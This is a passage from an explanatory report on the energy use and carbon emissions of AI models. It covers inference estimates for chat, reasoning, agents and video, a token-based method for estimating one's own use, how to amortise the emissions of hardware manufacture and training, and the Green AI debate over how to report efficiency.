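3. Use the closed model's published speed and response delay to work out how many requests probably share its chips, and read the energy at that level from the open models' measurements.
4. Report a range instead of a single value.

Google serves Gemini on its own TPUs, whose energy use outsiders cannot measure. CLEER's estimates for Gemini models therefore start from Google's disclosed accelerator energy and adjust it for each model's speed. Because of this, agreement between CLEER's estimate and Google's 0.24 Wh would not independently confirm either figure.

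Sustainable AI Group found that the energy used for the same task can vary more than 30-fold depending on the model. The most capable tiers used nearly four times as much energy as the light ones. Price was an imperfect guide to energy use, since the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy in about one comparison in five. Newer models were no more efficient than older ones. This need not contradict Google's 33-fold fall in the energy of its typical prompt, because a company can achieve such a fall by sending most prompts to a small model, even if its largest models use as much energy as before.

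Saporiti (2026) reports in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale* that Anthropic's models have the highest estimates. The data did not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4 Argon when he wrote in October.

CLEER's weakness is that it relies on speed, which is only indirect evidence of energy use. A provider can make a large model fast by spreading it over more chips with fewer users, or make a small one slow by serving many users on the same chips. Prices, queues and undisclosed hardware also affect speed. Gamazaychikov told Heatmap that providers who think the estimates are wrong should "prove it with some actual data". Until they do, the rankings between tiers are more trustworthy than the watt-hour estimates for any one model.

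The group's dashboard assumes by default that gas generators at the data centre supply the power, at 640 g per kWh, and that the PUE is 1.45. These defaults give 2.2 times the emissions of the same work on the average American grid (350 g per kWh) at a PUE of 1.2. The dashboard also assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so a model that writes longer answers will use more energy than its ranking suggests.

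### Reasoning

In AI Energy Score's tests, reasoning used about 30 times as much energy on average as answering without it. Llopis-Garcia assumes that a reasoning answer has 25 times the usual output, within a range of 10 to 50. For the frontier class, that raises the estimated energy of a chat answer from 0.37 Wh to 4.8 Wh. The increase is 13-fold rather than 25-fold because the energy used to process the prompt stays the same.

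In early 2025, about 5% of conversations on Anthropic's Claude website used a reasoning mode. Under these assumptions, that share raises the mean energy of an answer by 60% and leaves the median unchanged. The share has probably grown since, because the main assistants now turn reasoning on automatically.

Longer reasoning doesn't always lead to a better answer. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* describes a study in which the standard model Qwen 2.5 was about as accurate as the reasoning model Cogito 70B while producing less than a third of the emissions.

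### Agents

An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor. It rereads the whole history of the task at every step. Sustainable AI Group estimates that a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and a heavy session over 100 times as much. Parolari (2026) reports in *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros* that researchers at the Korean university KAIST found some agent queries use up to 136.5 times as much energy as a chatbot query, partly because GPUs stay powered while they wait for a tool to respond.

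In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published by Skeptical Science, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated the energy he used with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from its logs. Over eight weeks in 2026, his 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model requests and used 3.2 billion tokens, of which about 96% were cached and only 0.4% were output. He applied three published methods to these counts and estimated a total of 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. This is about 150 Wh per prompt, some 600 times the Gemini median. At the American average of 341 g of CO2e per kWh, the total comes to 58 kg.

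Llopis-Garcia's weights give a similar result. They imply about 130 kWh if all the work ran on a frontier-class model, with three-quarters of it from cached tokens. The weight of a cached token is the least-measured input, but it affects the estimate for agents most. Changing it from 5% to 2% or 10% moves the total to about 70 or 230 kWh.

Hausfather, a heavy user, used about 600 Wh in his median session, while another user, Simon Couch, estimated 41 Wh for his. Masley's calculator gives 459 Wh for a session of 100,000 tokens, about 85 times the energy per token calculated from Hausfather's logs. The two figures probably count tokens differently, since an agent with 100,000 tokens of history rereads them at each step. A figure "per agent task" means little without the total number of tokens the agent processed.

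### Images and video

Generating an image can take less energy than generating a text answer. In figures that *MIT Technology Review* published in 2025 and Willison summarises, a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image from the open model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium took 2,282 J (0.63 Wh), while a text answer from the much larger Llama 3.1 405B took 6,706 J (1.9 Wh).

Generating a five-second clip with the open model CogVideoX took 700 times the energy of a high-quality image. At 0.63 Wh for a standard image, that is about 440 Wh, as much as 1,800 median Gemini prompts. The true figure is probably higher because high-quality images take more energy than standard ones. This estimate rests on one open model from before 2026, and commercial video generators may use more or less energy. Llopis-Garcia leaves images, audio and video out of his method because the benchmark he relies on has no measurements of them.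 The BBC, Spotify, Sky and Netflix funded a review of the evidence, Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026).

### Estimating one's own use from token counts

The following steps use Llopis-Garcia's values and cover electricity only.

1. Find the tokens for a period, split into new input, cached input and output. Billing exports and the logs of coding agents usually have them. Check for duplicates, because Claude Code repeats a response's token count on several lines, and adding up every line overstates the total about 2.2 times. Billed output already includes hidden reasoning.
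2. If only the number of messages is available, assume 928 input and 282 output tokens for a short chat exchange, or 3,293 and 383 for one about a long document. For an agent, count requests to the model instead of typed prompts, at about 84,600 input tokens (91% of them cached) and 400 output tokens each.
3. Convert the counts to effective tokens, the number of output tokens that would use the same energy:

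$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\text{output} + 0.30 \times \text{new input} + 0.05 \times \text{cached input}}{1.339}$$

The divisor is there because the benchmark's energy per output token already includes the energy of reading the prompts.

4. Multiply each million effective tokens by 0.072 kWh for a small model, 0.236 for a middle one or 0.878 for a frontier one. If the provider doesn't disclose the size, use the price tier, so that a "mini" or "flash" model counts as small.
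5. Multiply by the carbon intensity of the grid that serves the model, or by a world average if the location is unknown.
6. Give a high case as well. A less efficient serving set-up can raise the energy by two to three times.

Someone who uses an open model can replace the class value with a measurement of that model. ML.ENERGY lists many of these measurements, and *From Prompts to Power* (2025) measured 155 model designs on 21 GPU set-ups.

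Suppose a programmer's agent processes 300 million tokens in a month on a frontier model: 285 million cached, 12 million new input and 3 million output. The formula gives 15.6 million effective tokens, or 13.7 kWh, which is 5.5 kg of CO2e on a grid that emits 400 g per kWh. Treating all 300 million as output would give 197 kWh, about 14 times as much energy. With the lowest and highest weights for cached tokens, 2% and 10%, the totals are about 8 and 23 kWh.

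Someone who knows only how much they spent has to assume that energy use rises with price. Wickham (2026) does this in *What's the environmental impact of my AI usage?*, which estimates the impact of nearly $6,000 of tokens bought in six months. He calculates the power of a server with eight of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs (12.7 kW before cooling), works out the impact per token for the open model Kimi K3, and scales it to his other models by cost. This is better than applying general factors for computer services to AI bills, as many companies do. Llopis-Garcia found that those factors give 1.7 to 12.3 times his physical estimate. But CLEER found that the cheaper model often uses more energy, so Wickham's scaling by cost can also mislead, and token counts are worth finding.

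## Sharing out the emissions of making hardware and training models

Manufacturing a server or training a model causes large emissions once, and people then use the result for months or years. To assign a share of these emissions to one job or answer, accountants divide them by all the use the server or model will get, which is called amortisation. The main difficulty is measuring the total emissions for hardware and predicting the total use for models.

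### Measuring the emissions of a chip

Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, took apart an NVIDIA A100, the type of GPU that trained BLOOM. They weighed and measured its parts, removed the packaging from some of the chips to measure the silicon inside, and ground up most of the components to measure their metal content. They then matched each quantity to a database of emissions from making electronics. They calculated the card's emissions as 127.6 kg of CO2e up to the factory gate, or 141 kg with air freight and disposal. The processor and its memory accounted for about 82% of the factory-gate figure because making them takes a lot of energy.

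The laboratory work raised the carbon figure by less than 2%, but it raised the figure for depletion of metals and minerals by a third. Switching to another database changed the result for the processor and memory by about 50%. The main weakness in the estimate is therefore the data on chip factories rather than the list of parts.

NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kg of CO2e for a board that carries eight H100 GPUs, or 164 kg per GPU. NVIDIA's figure for the next generation, the B200, is 2,274 kg per board, or 284 kg per GPU, and memory accounts for 49% of it. A consultancy calculated the figures, partly from suppliers' data, and a third party reviewed them. The figures leave out the rest of the server, and NVIDIA publishes too little of the calculation for outsiders to reproduce them.

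In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), Schneider, Xu and colleagues at Google assessed five of the company's TPUs and found that making and delivering one chip emitted 208–585 kg. Its share of the host server, the ordinary computer that controls the accelerators, added 106–299 kg. The chip figures are well above the 150 kg that Luccioni and colleagues used for each of BLOOM's GPUs, a placeholder that its original source called "arbitrary". Falk and colleagues' 141 kg suggests that the placeholder was about right for an A100, but it would be too low for newer accelerators.

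*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimated the emissions from making 174 NVIDIA workstation cards released between 2013 and 2024. Emissions per card rose steadily, driven by larger chips and more memory. The model uses the same emission rate per gigabyte of memory for every card, which may exaggerate the growth because manufacturers now fit more gigabytes on the same area of silicon. It also uses a single rate per square centimetre of processor, which tends to understate the growth because newer chips have finer circuits that take more energy to make.

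Manufacturing emissions per unit of computing are falling because newer chips are much faster. NVIDIA calculates that they fell 24% between the H100 and the B200, from 0.66 g to 0.50 g per billion billion operations.

### A run's share of the servers

These emissions are usually allocated by time. The hypothetical run uses its servers for 1,000 of the 35,040 hours in a four-year service life, so it takes on 2.9% of each server's embodied emissions. Manufacturing and delivering a server with eight of Google's v6e chips emits about 4,660 kg. The run's share is 133 kg for each of its 125 servers, or 16.6 tonnes in total. The result depends on whose estimate of the server's embodied emissions the developer uses.

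| Hardware | What the figure covers | Embodied emissions per accelerator (kg) | The invented run's share (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Falk and colleagues) | Card, delivery and disposal | 141 | 4.0 |
| H100 (NVIDIA) | Board of eight GPUs | 164 | 4.7 |
| B200 (NVIDIA) | Board of eight GPUs | 284 | 8.1 |
| TPU v6e (Schneider and colleagues) | Chip and host server | 583 | 16.6 |
| TPU v5p (Schneider and colleagues) | Chip and host server | 884 | 25.2 |

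The 13 tonnes in the earlier boundary statement falls inside this range. Constructing the data centre adds about 2 tonnes at Google's rate for the v6e, which brings the total for that chip to 18.7 tonnes. Racks and network equipment would add more, but Google's figures exclude them.

The assumed service life is a convention, and it affects the result as much as the choice between many of these figures. With v6e servers, the run's 16.6 tonnes becomes 22.2 if the servers last three years, as Falk and colleagues assume, and 11.1 if they last six, as Google assumes. Luccioni and colleagues and Falk and colleagues nearly agree on the emissions from making one A100. For BLOOM's final run, however, Luccioni and colleagues attribute 3.6 tonnes to GPU manufacture, assuming that a GPU works for 85% of a six-year life, while Falk and colleagues attribute 5.8 tonnes, assuming that it works for all of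 a three-year life.

Falk and colleagues' formula divides a card's manufacturing emissions by its active hours only, so the jobs it runs are also assigned the emissions for its idle time. If the invented run's servers were active for 70% of their four-year life, the run's share would rise from 16.6 to 23.8 tonnes.

Old hardware often moves to lighter work. At Jean Zay, the French supercomputer, GPUs spend about six years on intensive computing and several more on easier jobs, so Léobet and colleagues spread their manufacturing emissions over ten years. Doing the same for the invented run would cut its share to 6.7 tonnes. But a ten-year-old chip does much less work per hour than a new one, so assigning the same emissions to every hour shifts emissions from the training runs that prompted the purchase to the lighter jobs that followed.

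Second-hand sales raise the same problem between companies. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which describes running a large language model on discarded GPUs that cost about $60 each, gives two figures for the GPUs' manufacturing emissions. One assigns the full amount to the second owner again, and the other assigns none, which is consistent only if the first owner has already counted all of it.

### Why the embodied share varies

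Bashir and colleagues at Amazon quote two published results for the embodied share of computing's emissions: 14.5%, from Mistral's life-cycle assessment, and 20–30%, from a 2021 study of computing hardware. Such figures vary partly because some are percentages of operational emissions and others are percentages of the total. According to *To Store or To Regenerate* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, manufacturing GPUs adds 16% to their operational emissions, or 14% of the total.

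The carbon intensity of the electricity has a larger effect on manufacturing's share of the total. Manufacturing emissions are the same wherever the machine is used, so their share grows when cleaner electricity reduces operational emissions. Schneider and colleagues' results for the v6e show this over a six-year life. Its embodied emissions, including the data centre, are 692 kg in every case.

| How the electricity is counted | Intensity (g per kWh) | Operational emissions (kg) | Embodied share |
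|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the grids Google used in 2023 | 366 | 5,759 | 11% |
| Clean power matched by the hour | 212 | 3,305 | 17% |
| Clean power matched by the year | 135 | 2,141 | 24% |
| Hypothetical: 90% clean in every hour, at every site | 31 | 509 | 58% |

The first three rows describe the same chip using the same electricity in the same year, so the accounting alone moves the share from 11% to 24%. Manufacturing causes more emissions than operation when the electricity emits less than about 44 g per kWh. Falk and colleagues found the same effect of cleaner electricity when comparing real locations. Manufacturing, delivering and disposing of an A100 caused 13% of the card's emissions for training BLOOM in France, but only about 3% for training GPT-4 in Iowa.

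The embodied share depends on more than the grid. Mistral's is only 14.5%, even though Mistral counted clean French electricity. How hard the machines work also affects the share. The invented run's 18.7 tonnes of embodied emissions are only 4% of its total, partly because its accelerators use about four times as much electricity per hour as Google's chips average over their lives. On a grid at 50 g per kWh, the run's operational emissions would fall to 60 tonnes and the embodied share would rise to 24%.

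Schneider and colleagues attribute about 25% of AI hardware's life-cycle emissions to manufacturing, using Google's market-based rate, but manufacturing by Google's suppliers caused about 32% of the company's reported emissions in 2023. The shares differ mainly because company accounts count all the emissions from making new hardware in the year it is bought, which raises the share for a company that is expanding. The 32% also includes equipment unrelated to AI.

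### Emissions already spent

Noman Bashir, who led the Amazon paper, had argued earlier in *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy* (Bashir, Gohil and colleagues, 2024) that embodied emissions should not influence where a job runs. These emissions happened before the server arrived, so no scheduling decision can reduce them, and including them in the decision can even raise emissions.

Suppose two installed servers can both run a job. The older one would use 10 kWh, and its manufacturing emissions have been fully amortised. The newer one would use 8 kWh, but the job would be assigned 1 kg of its manufacturing emissions. At 400 g per kWh, the job's total is 4.0 kg on the older server and 4.2 kg on the newer one. A scheduler that minimises this total picks the older server, which adds 0.8 kg of power-station emissions and saves no manufacturing emissions, because both servers have already been made.

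This argument holds as long as the servers would otherwise have been idle. When a fleet is full, extra jobs lead the operator to buy more servers, and the emissions from manufacturing those are not yet sunk. Falk and colleagues make the related point that keeping GPUs busier and using them for longer means fewer need to be made for the same amount of work. A scheduler that ignores manufacturing emissions also tends to send work to the newest machines, which may encourage an operator to retire the old ones early.

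Both positions follow from counting only the emissions that a decision can still change. When an operator considers replacing a server, the emissions from making the old one are irrelevant, but those from making the new one count in full. Suppose the old server's electricity emits 8 tonnes a year on a grid at 400 g per kWh, and a replacement would do the same work for 6.5 tonnes. Making the replacement emits 4.7 tonnes, so replacing the server saves carbon if the new one lasts more than about three years. On a grid at 50 g per kWh, the replacement would save only 0.19 tonnes a year and would take 25 years to make up for the emissions from its manufacture.

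The emissions from training a released model have also already occurred, so a customer who picks one released model over another changes only the emissions from serving. Amortised figures therefore belong in disclosures and comparisons of whole products, but they are a poor guide to whether to send one more prompt.

### Training emissions per answer

The formula for a model has the same form as the one for a server:

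$$\text{training emissions per answer} = \frac{\text{total training emissions}}{\text{answers over the model's lifetime}}$$

If the model from the invented run gives a billion answers, its 480 tonnes of training emissions come to 0.48 g per answer. Over a hundred billion answers, they come to 0.0048 g each. Going by Google's energy figure for Gemini, serving a typical text prompt emits about 0.10 g on a grid that emits 400 g per kWh, so serving emissions would equal training emissions after about 4.8 billion answers. Including experiments at Olmo 3's ratio would raise the training total to 2,530 tonnes, which serving would match after about 25 billion answers.

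Dividing emissions by the number of answers gives a one-word classification the same share as a 4,000-token conversation. Bashir and colleagues compare several functional units, and the main candidates are requests, tokens and device-seconds (the time a processor spends on the work). Suppose the model from the invented run gives a billion answers in its life: 800 million short chat answers, 100 million summaries of long documents and 100 million reasoning answers. The table shows the same 480 tonnes divided by each unit.

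| Kind of answer | Output tokens | Device-seconds | Charge by request (g) | By output token (g) | By device-second (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 200 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Document summary | 200 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning | 5,000 | 25 | 0.48 | 3.53 | 3.08 |

Requests are the easiest unit to count and forecast, but dividing emissions equally among them assigns too much to simple questions. Dividing by output tokens corrects most of this error, and the tokens already appear on customers' bills, but they don't reflect the computing needed to read a long document. They also don't exist for images or sound. Device-seconds follow the computing most closely and work for any kind of model, but users can't see them, and a developer has to forecast both the number of future requests and how much computing they will need.

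Bashir and colleagues recommend dividing emissions by tokens for text-only services and by device-seconds for mixed services or comparisons between companies, with a second unit reported alongside the main one. They reject dividing by revenue because a model would then look cleaner just because it was more profitable. One of their objections to tokens is that a short piece of reasoning can use more computing than a longer plain answer. This matters mostly when a provider doesn't count hidden reasoning tokens, since a given model does roughly the same arithmetic for each token it generates.

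### Forecasting a model's lifetime

A developer who publishes a figure at release has to guess how many answers the model will give. Bashir and colleagues list how long several models lasted before their developers withdrew or replaced them: about 13 months for Claude 2, 14 for Llama 2, 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25 for GPT-4. For an open model such as Llama 2, the figure is a lower limit, because people can keep running the model after a successor appears.

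Usage is even harder to predict than lifetime. Traffic to ChatGPT rose by 55% after OpenAI released GPT-4o. A rise of that size, if it lasts, cuts the training emissions assigned to each request by 35% (Bashir and colleagues give 40%). Outsiders can't forecast usage because providers treat the lifetime token count as a trade secret, as *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* points out.

The Amazon paper proposes that developers publish a cautious estimate, revise it every quarter or year, and calculate a final figure when they retire the model. If the invented run's developer expects 20 billion answers, it assigns 0.024 g to each. If a better model arrives early and the total reaches only 8 billion, those answers account for 192 tonnes, leaving 288 tonnes unassigned. The final figure should then be 0.06 g per answer, two and a half times the original. Without this last step, developers could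 understate their emissions by overestimating how many answers their models will produce.

### When training dominates

Bashir and colleagues calculate training's share of the emissions per request for a frontier model that took 45,000 MWh to train. With *T* for training emissions, *N* for lifetime requests and *c* for the emissions from serving one request, the share is

$$f = \frac{T}{T + N c}$$

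They don't state the energy per request or the lifetime behind their results, but assuming 0.35 Wh and 25 months (760 days) reproduces all of them. At 100 million requests a day, the model answers 76 billion requests over its lifetime, which uses 26,600 MWh. Training accounts for 45,000 MWh of the 71,600 MWh total, or 63%. The wider boundary, which adds experiments and hardware, makes the training figure about five times larger, as it did for BLOOM.

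| Requests per day | Electricity for serving (MWh) | Training's share, final run only | Training's share, wider boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2,660 | 94% | 99% |
| 100 million | 26,600 | 63% | 89% |
| 2.5 billion | 665,000 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 billion | 2,660,000 | 2% | 8% |

Training and serving produce equal emissions at about 170 million requests a day. OpenAI has reported more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, but several models share that traffic and each had its own training run, so training's share is probably higher than 6% for any one of them.

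The calculation also assumes that training and serving use equally clean electricity. If the developer trained the model at 50 g per kWh and served it at 400 g, training's share at 100 million requests a day would fall from 63% to 17%. Longer answers would also lower the share, from 63% to 11% at the 4.8 Wh estimated earlier for a reasoning answer from a frontier model.

Bashir and colleagues conclude that two defensible reports on the same model could differ more than a hundredfold in the training emissions they assign to each request. They multiply a factor of five for the boundary, 6–25 for the functional unit and two for the lifetime. This overstates the disagreement about an average request, because changing the functional unit moves emissions between requests without changing the average. Without that factor, the gap is about tenfold, plus any error in the daily traffic forecast, which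 could easily be larger.

### Many firms, one base model

When many firms adapt one open model, somebody has to decide who reports the emissions from training it. Meta put the emissions from training its two original Llama 3 models at about 2,290 tonnes, according to Raza and colleagues. If the developers of the 146 documented adaptations all reported the full amount, the total would be about 334,000 tonnes, counting the same emissions 146 times. An adaptation that takes 500 GPU-hours, the top of Raza and colleagues' range, emits roughly 0.15 tonnes, assuming the same emissions per GPU-hour as the original training.

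The life-cycle standard ISO 14044 offers three ways to handle a process that several products share, but Bashir and colleagues find that none of them works for training a public model that several firms adapt. Dividing the emissions by physical use would require knowing each firm's share of all the answers the model gives, which nobody can observe once the model is public. Dividing them by revenue would require figures that firms keep secret. Widening the study to cover all the products together doesn't work because the adapted models are not substitutes for one another. Three other conventions are possible.

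| Convention | What a firm that adapts Llama 3 reports | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original developer reports the training | Its own 0.15 tonnes | The adapted model looks almost free |
| The developer publishes a charge per download or request | 0.15 tonnes plus the charge | The sum is wrong if the developer's forecast is wrong |
| Each firm declares a fraction and explains it | 0.15 tonnes plus its chosen fraction | The fractions need not add up to 100% |

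If Meta had expected 10,000 downloads, each download would have been assigned 0.23 tonnes. With 50,000 downloads, the firms' reports would have added up to 11,450 tonnes, five times the actual emissions.

Leaving the training emissions with the original developer is the only one of the three methods that gives the right total without a forecast. Its weakness is easy to fix if a firm that adapts the model reports the base model's footprint on a separate line, without adding it to its own. Manufacturers already pass footprints along a supply chain in a similar way, and Bashir and colleagues suggest Catena-X, a data-sharing network that began in the car industry, as a template. The firm would need to know which model it started from and what that model emitted, and Raza and colleagues propose recording both on each model's public page. A firm that emitted 2 tonnes adapting the model from the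 invented run would report 2 tonnes as its own and list 480 as inherited.

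## Reporting efficiency alongside accuracy

Researchers who publish a new model usually report its accuracy, the share of test questions or images it gets right, but often leave out how much computation it took. Readers then cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better method or from more computation. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) proposed that researchers publish a measure of efficiency beside accuracy, and that conference reviewers give credit for improving either one.

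### The Green AI proposal

Schwartz and colleagues use the name Red AI for research that buys accuracy with massive computation. Green AI is research that gets new results without increasing computation, and ideally reduces it. They estimate the cost of a result, *R*, as

$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

*E* is the computation needed to process one example, *D* is the number of examples in the training data, and *H* is the number of experiments. Doubling any of the three doubles the total computation. Suppose the model from the invented run has 30 billion parameters and learned from 8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, *E* is 180 billion operations, and one run takes 1.44 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer experimented as much as the Olmo 3 team did, the project's total would equal about 5.3 such runs. The formula simplifies by treating every experiment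 as requiring the same amount of computation and ignoring repeated passes through the data.

All three factors were growing quickly in 2019. Google's BERT-large had about 350 million parameters, and OpenAI's largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. BERT-large was trained on 3 billion word pieces, and the later XLNet on 32 billion. Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks in one search for a better design.

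Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of computation, so each gain of the same size takes several times more computation than the last. If five more percentage points take ten times the computation, ten more take a hundred times. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of the image classifier ResNeXt, which needed almost 35% more arithmetic per image than its predecessor, ResNet, and was 0.5 points more accurate. Percentage points understate some gains, since going from 90% to 95% halves the errors. Schwartz and colleagues accept that large models were still worthwhile and that Red AI research is valuable, but they think too much research is of that kind.

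To check this, they sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted each paper's claimed main contribution. A paper could count under both accuracy and efficiency.

| Conference | Field | Aimed at accuracy | Aimed at efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | Language | 90% | 10% |
| NeurIPS 2018 | Machine learning in general | 80% | 55% |
| CVPR 2019 | Computer vision | 75% | 20% |

The efficiency figure for NeurIPS is high because many papers there prove how quickly an algorithm learns, which Schwartz and colleagues counted as efficiency. Every percentage is a multiple of five, which suggests a sample of 20 papers per conference. With samples that small, the differences between the three accuracy figures could be due to chance, but the majority favoring accuracy is too large to be explained that way.

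### Lower emissions and wider access

Schwartz and colleagues wanted to reduce emissions and to let people with little money take part in research. They wanted "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to write papers that leading conferences would accept. The Allen Institute for AI, where they did the work, had spent an estimated $25,000 training the language model Grover, and some estimates of the cost of training XLNet reached $250,000. Nobody could reproduce BERT-large's best results on a single GPU.

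Using less computation cuts both emissions and the cost of research, as long as researchers don't use the savings to run more experiments. Cleaner electricity cuts only emissions. Moving the invented run from a grid at 400 g per kWh to one at 50 g cuts its emissions from 480 tonnes to 60, but at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour the accelerators cost $2 million on either grid. This is one reason to report computation or electricity as well as carbon. Publishing trained models, which Schwartz and colleagues call a green success, cuts both emissions and cost because other researchers can adapt a model without training it again.

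### Five candidate measures

Schwartz and colleagues considered five efficiency measures, looking for one that would give the same value in any laboratory, at any time and on any hardware.

| Measure | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | The quantity that researchers want to reduce | Depends on the grid, so the same work scores differently by place and hour |
| Electricity | Does not depend on place or time, and many GPUs report it | Depends on the hardware |
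| Running time | Easy to record | Depends on the hardware and on other jobs running on it |
| Number of parameters | Does not depend on the hardware, and tracks memory use | Models of equal size can do very different amounts of work |
| Floating-point operations (FPO) | Does not depend on the hardware, and tracks energy and running time | Ignores memory, and depends on how programmers implement the model |

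"Green AI" recommended reporting the number of floating-point operations (FPO). A researcher can calculate it on paper by assigning a weight to each addition and multiplication and adding them up. Multiplying a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers by a list of 1,000 numbers takes a million multiplications and nearly a million additions, or about 2 million operations. The count is the same on a laptop and a supercomputer, so researchers can use it to distinguish an improvement in the method from an improvement in the chip.

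A model's parameter count doesn't reliably indicate how much computation it does. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has more parameters than ResNet but requires far fewer floating-point operations (FPO), and is much less accurate.

### Objections to counting operations

The main objection to FPO is that it leaves out the energy chips use to move data to and from memory (see the section on measurement). *Towards Green AI with tensor networks* (Memmel, Menzen and colleagues, 2022) notes that an operation count does not reflect improvements in how a program uses memory.

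This effect can be large in weather models. Dainelli and colleagues cite a test of the SFNO model in which engineers replaced the real training data with synthetic data, so that the GPUs no longer had to wait for files. The model then processed data 44 times as fast. In another project, engineers reduced the number of files opened for each training sample from about ninety to nine. They project that a full training run on the same data will take 1.3 hours instead of 54. Neither change affects the model's operation count, so a comparison by FPO would show no saving, even though both reduce energy use. The energy falls by less than the running time because a waiting GPU draws less power than a busy one.

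Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning*, compared the number of floating-point operations (FPO) with measured energy use for image classifiers. Energy use rose with FPO among models of the same design, but the relationship was weak across different designs. FPO is therefore least reliable for comparing a new kind of model with an old one, which is the comparison Schwartz and colleagues most wanted to make.

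Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that any single measure of efficiency can mislead, because the ranking of models depends on the measure. Suppose two models give equally good answers. One uses all of its 10 billion parameters for every token and fits on one GPU. The other is a mixture of experts that uses only 5 billion of its 40 billion parameters for each token but needs two GPUs to hold them all. Each GPU draws 600 W.

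| Measure | Model using all its parameters | Mixture of experts | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | First model |
| Operations per output token | 20 billion | 10 billion | Mixture of experts |
| Output tokens per second | 2,000 | 3,000 | Mixture of experts |
| GPU energy per output token | 0.3 J | 0.4 J | First model |

A developer who publishes only one of these rows can pick the one that favours the new model. Memmel and colleagues recommend reporting several measures and naming the hardware. If a paper can report only one measure, measured electricity is the better choice for a footprint, because it includes memory traffic and waiting time and anyone can convert it to carbon. Electricity use depends on the chip, as Schwartz and colleagues point out, but researchers can run both models on the same machine, and tracking tools have made measurement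 much easier than it was in 2019. FPO remains useful for comparing designs before they are trained.

### Plotting accuracy against energy

Schwartz and colleagues also asked researchers to publish accuracy at several computing budgets, because the best model can depend on the budget. The plot below does this for two invented designs, A and B, each trained four times, with every run using ten times as much electricity as the one before. The largest version of B is the invented run, whose servers used 1,000 MWh.

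```
Accuracy
  90% |                                      B
  85% |
  80% |                          B           A
  75% |                          A
  70% |              A
  65% |              B
  60% |  A
  55% |
  50% |
  45% |  B
      +--+-----------+-----------+-----------+--
         1           10         100        1,000
           Training electricity (MWh, log scale)
```

A leaderboard that lists each design's best score would give B 90% and A 80%. The plot also shows that A is more accurate below about 30 MWh, so a small laboratory should prefer it, and that A needs 1,000 MWh to reach 80%, while B needs 100. Raising B from 80% to 90% takes another 900 MWh, which emits 432 tonnes of CO2e at a PUE of 1.2 on a grid that emits 400 g/kWh. The extra ten points may be worth that in a medical tool but not in a spelling checker, and readers can judge this when both accuracy and energy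 use are reported.

A model that many people will use needs a second plot, with energy per answer instead of training electricity on the horizontal axis. If B used 0.1 Wh more per answer than A, the difference would reach 1,000 MWh after 10 billion answers, as much as the whole training run.

### How the meaning of "Green AI" spread

The term "Green AI" spread faster than the practice, and its meaning changed. *Green AI* (Rojahn and Grum, 2025), a review of 103 works, collects the definitions in use. The version of their paper that Schwartz and colleagues published in 2020 has a weaker definition than the 2019 version, saying that Green AI takes computational cost "into account" and encourages researchers to reduce it. A result that needed twice the computation could be green under the 2020 definition if the researchers had considered the computational cost, but not under the 2019 one.

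Later writers added carbon, water, and the mining and manufacturing behind the hardware to the definition. One 2023 version includes using AI to reduce humanity's effect on nature, for example by cutting a factory's emissions, which Schwartz and colleagues had treated as a separate subject. Rojahn and Grum propose a definition that asks for the least environmental harm and the greatest benefit over a system's whole life, including better working conditions and product quality. They concede that it lacks operational detail. The 2019 definition was narrow, but readers could check whether a paper met it.

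Most Green AI research stayed close to the term's original meaning. *A Systematic Review of Green AI* (Verdecchia, Sallou and Cruz, 2023) examined 98 studies, the latest from 2022. Of these, 81 addressed energy efficiency, 20 carbon footprint and 9 wider ecological effects, with some studies counted more than once. The review reports energy savings of 13% to 115%. A saving can't exceed 100%, so the top figure is probably the extra energy the worse method used, as a percentage of what the better one used. If so, switching to the better method saves 53%.

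### How many papers report energy or emissions

More research is being published on efficiency, but ordinary papers do not necessarily report their own. Henderson and colleagues sampled 100 papers from the 2019 NeurIPS conference and found that one measured energy and none reported carbon emissions. They proposed that researchers log energy automatically and publish it with the emissions, the hardware, and the assumed PUE and grid carbon intensity. They also released the Experiment Impact Tracker for this logging.

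Conferences have adopted a weaker form of efficiency reporting. NeurIPS now asks authors to state in a checklist what machines they used, how much computing each run took, and whether the whole project took more computing than the paper describes. Authors can answer in GPU-hours without measuring energy, though their answers help outsiders estimate the electricity used.

More recent evidence covers narrower groups of models. Dainelli and colleagues cite a survey of twelve leading weather and climate models, of which three had no reported computing figure and the other nine had figures for the final run only. On Hugging Face, as an earlier section described, fewer than 0.2% of models have any emissions information. *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* states that most AI papers still report only GPU-hours, operation counts or model size, but gives no count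 to support this. *From Cradle to Cloud* found that even studies of AI's environmental impact rely mainly on CO2e estimates based on rough proxies rather than measurements, and that the studies' differing scopes and methods make their results hard to compare.

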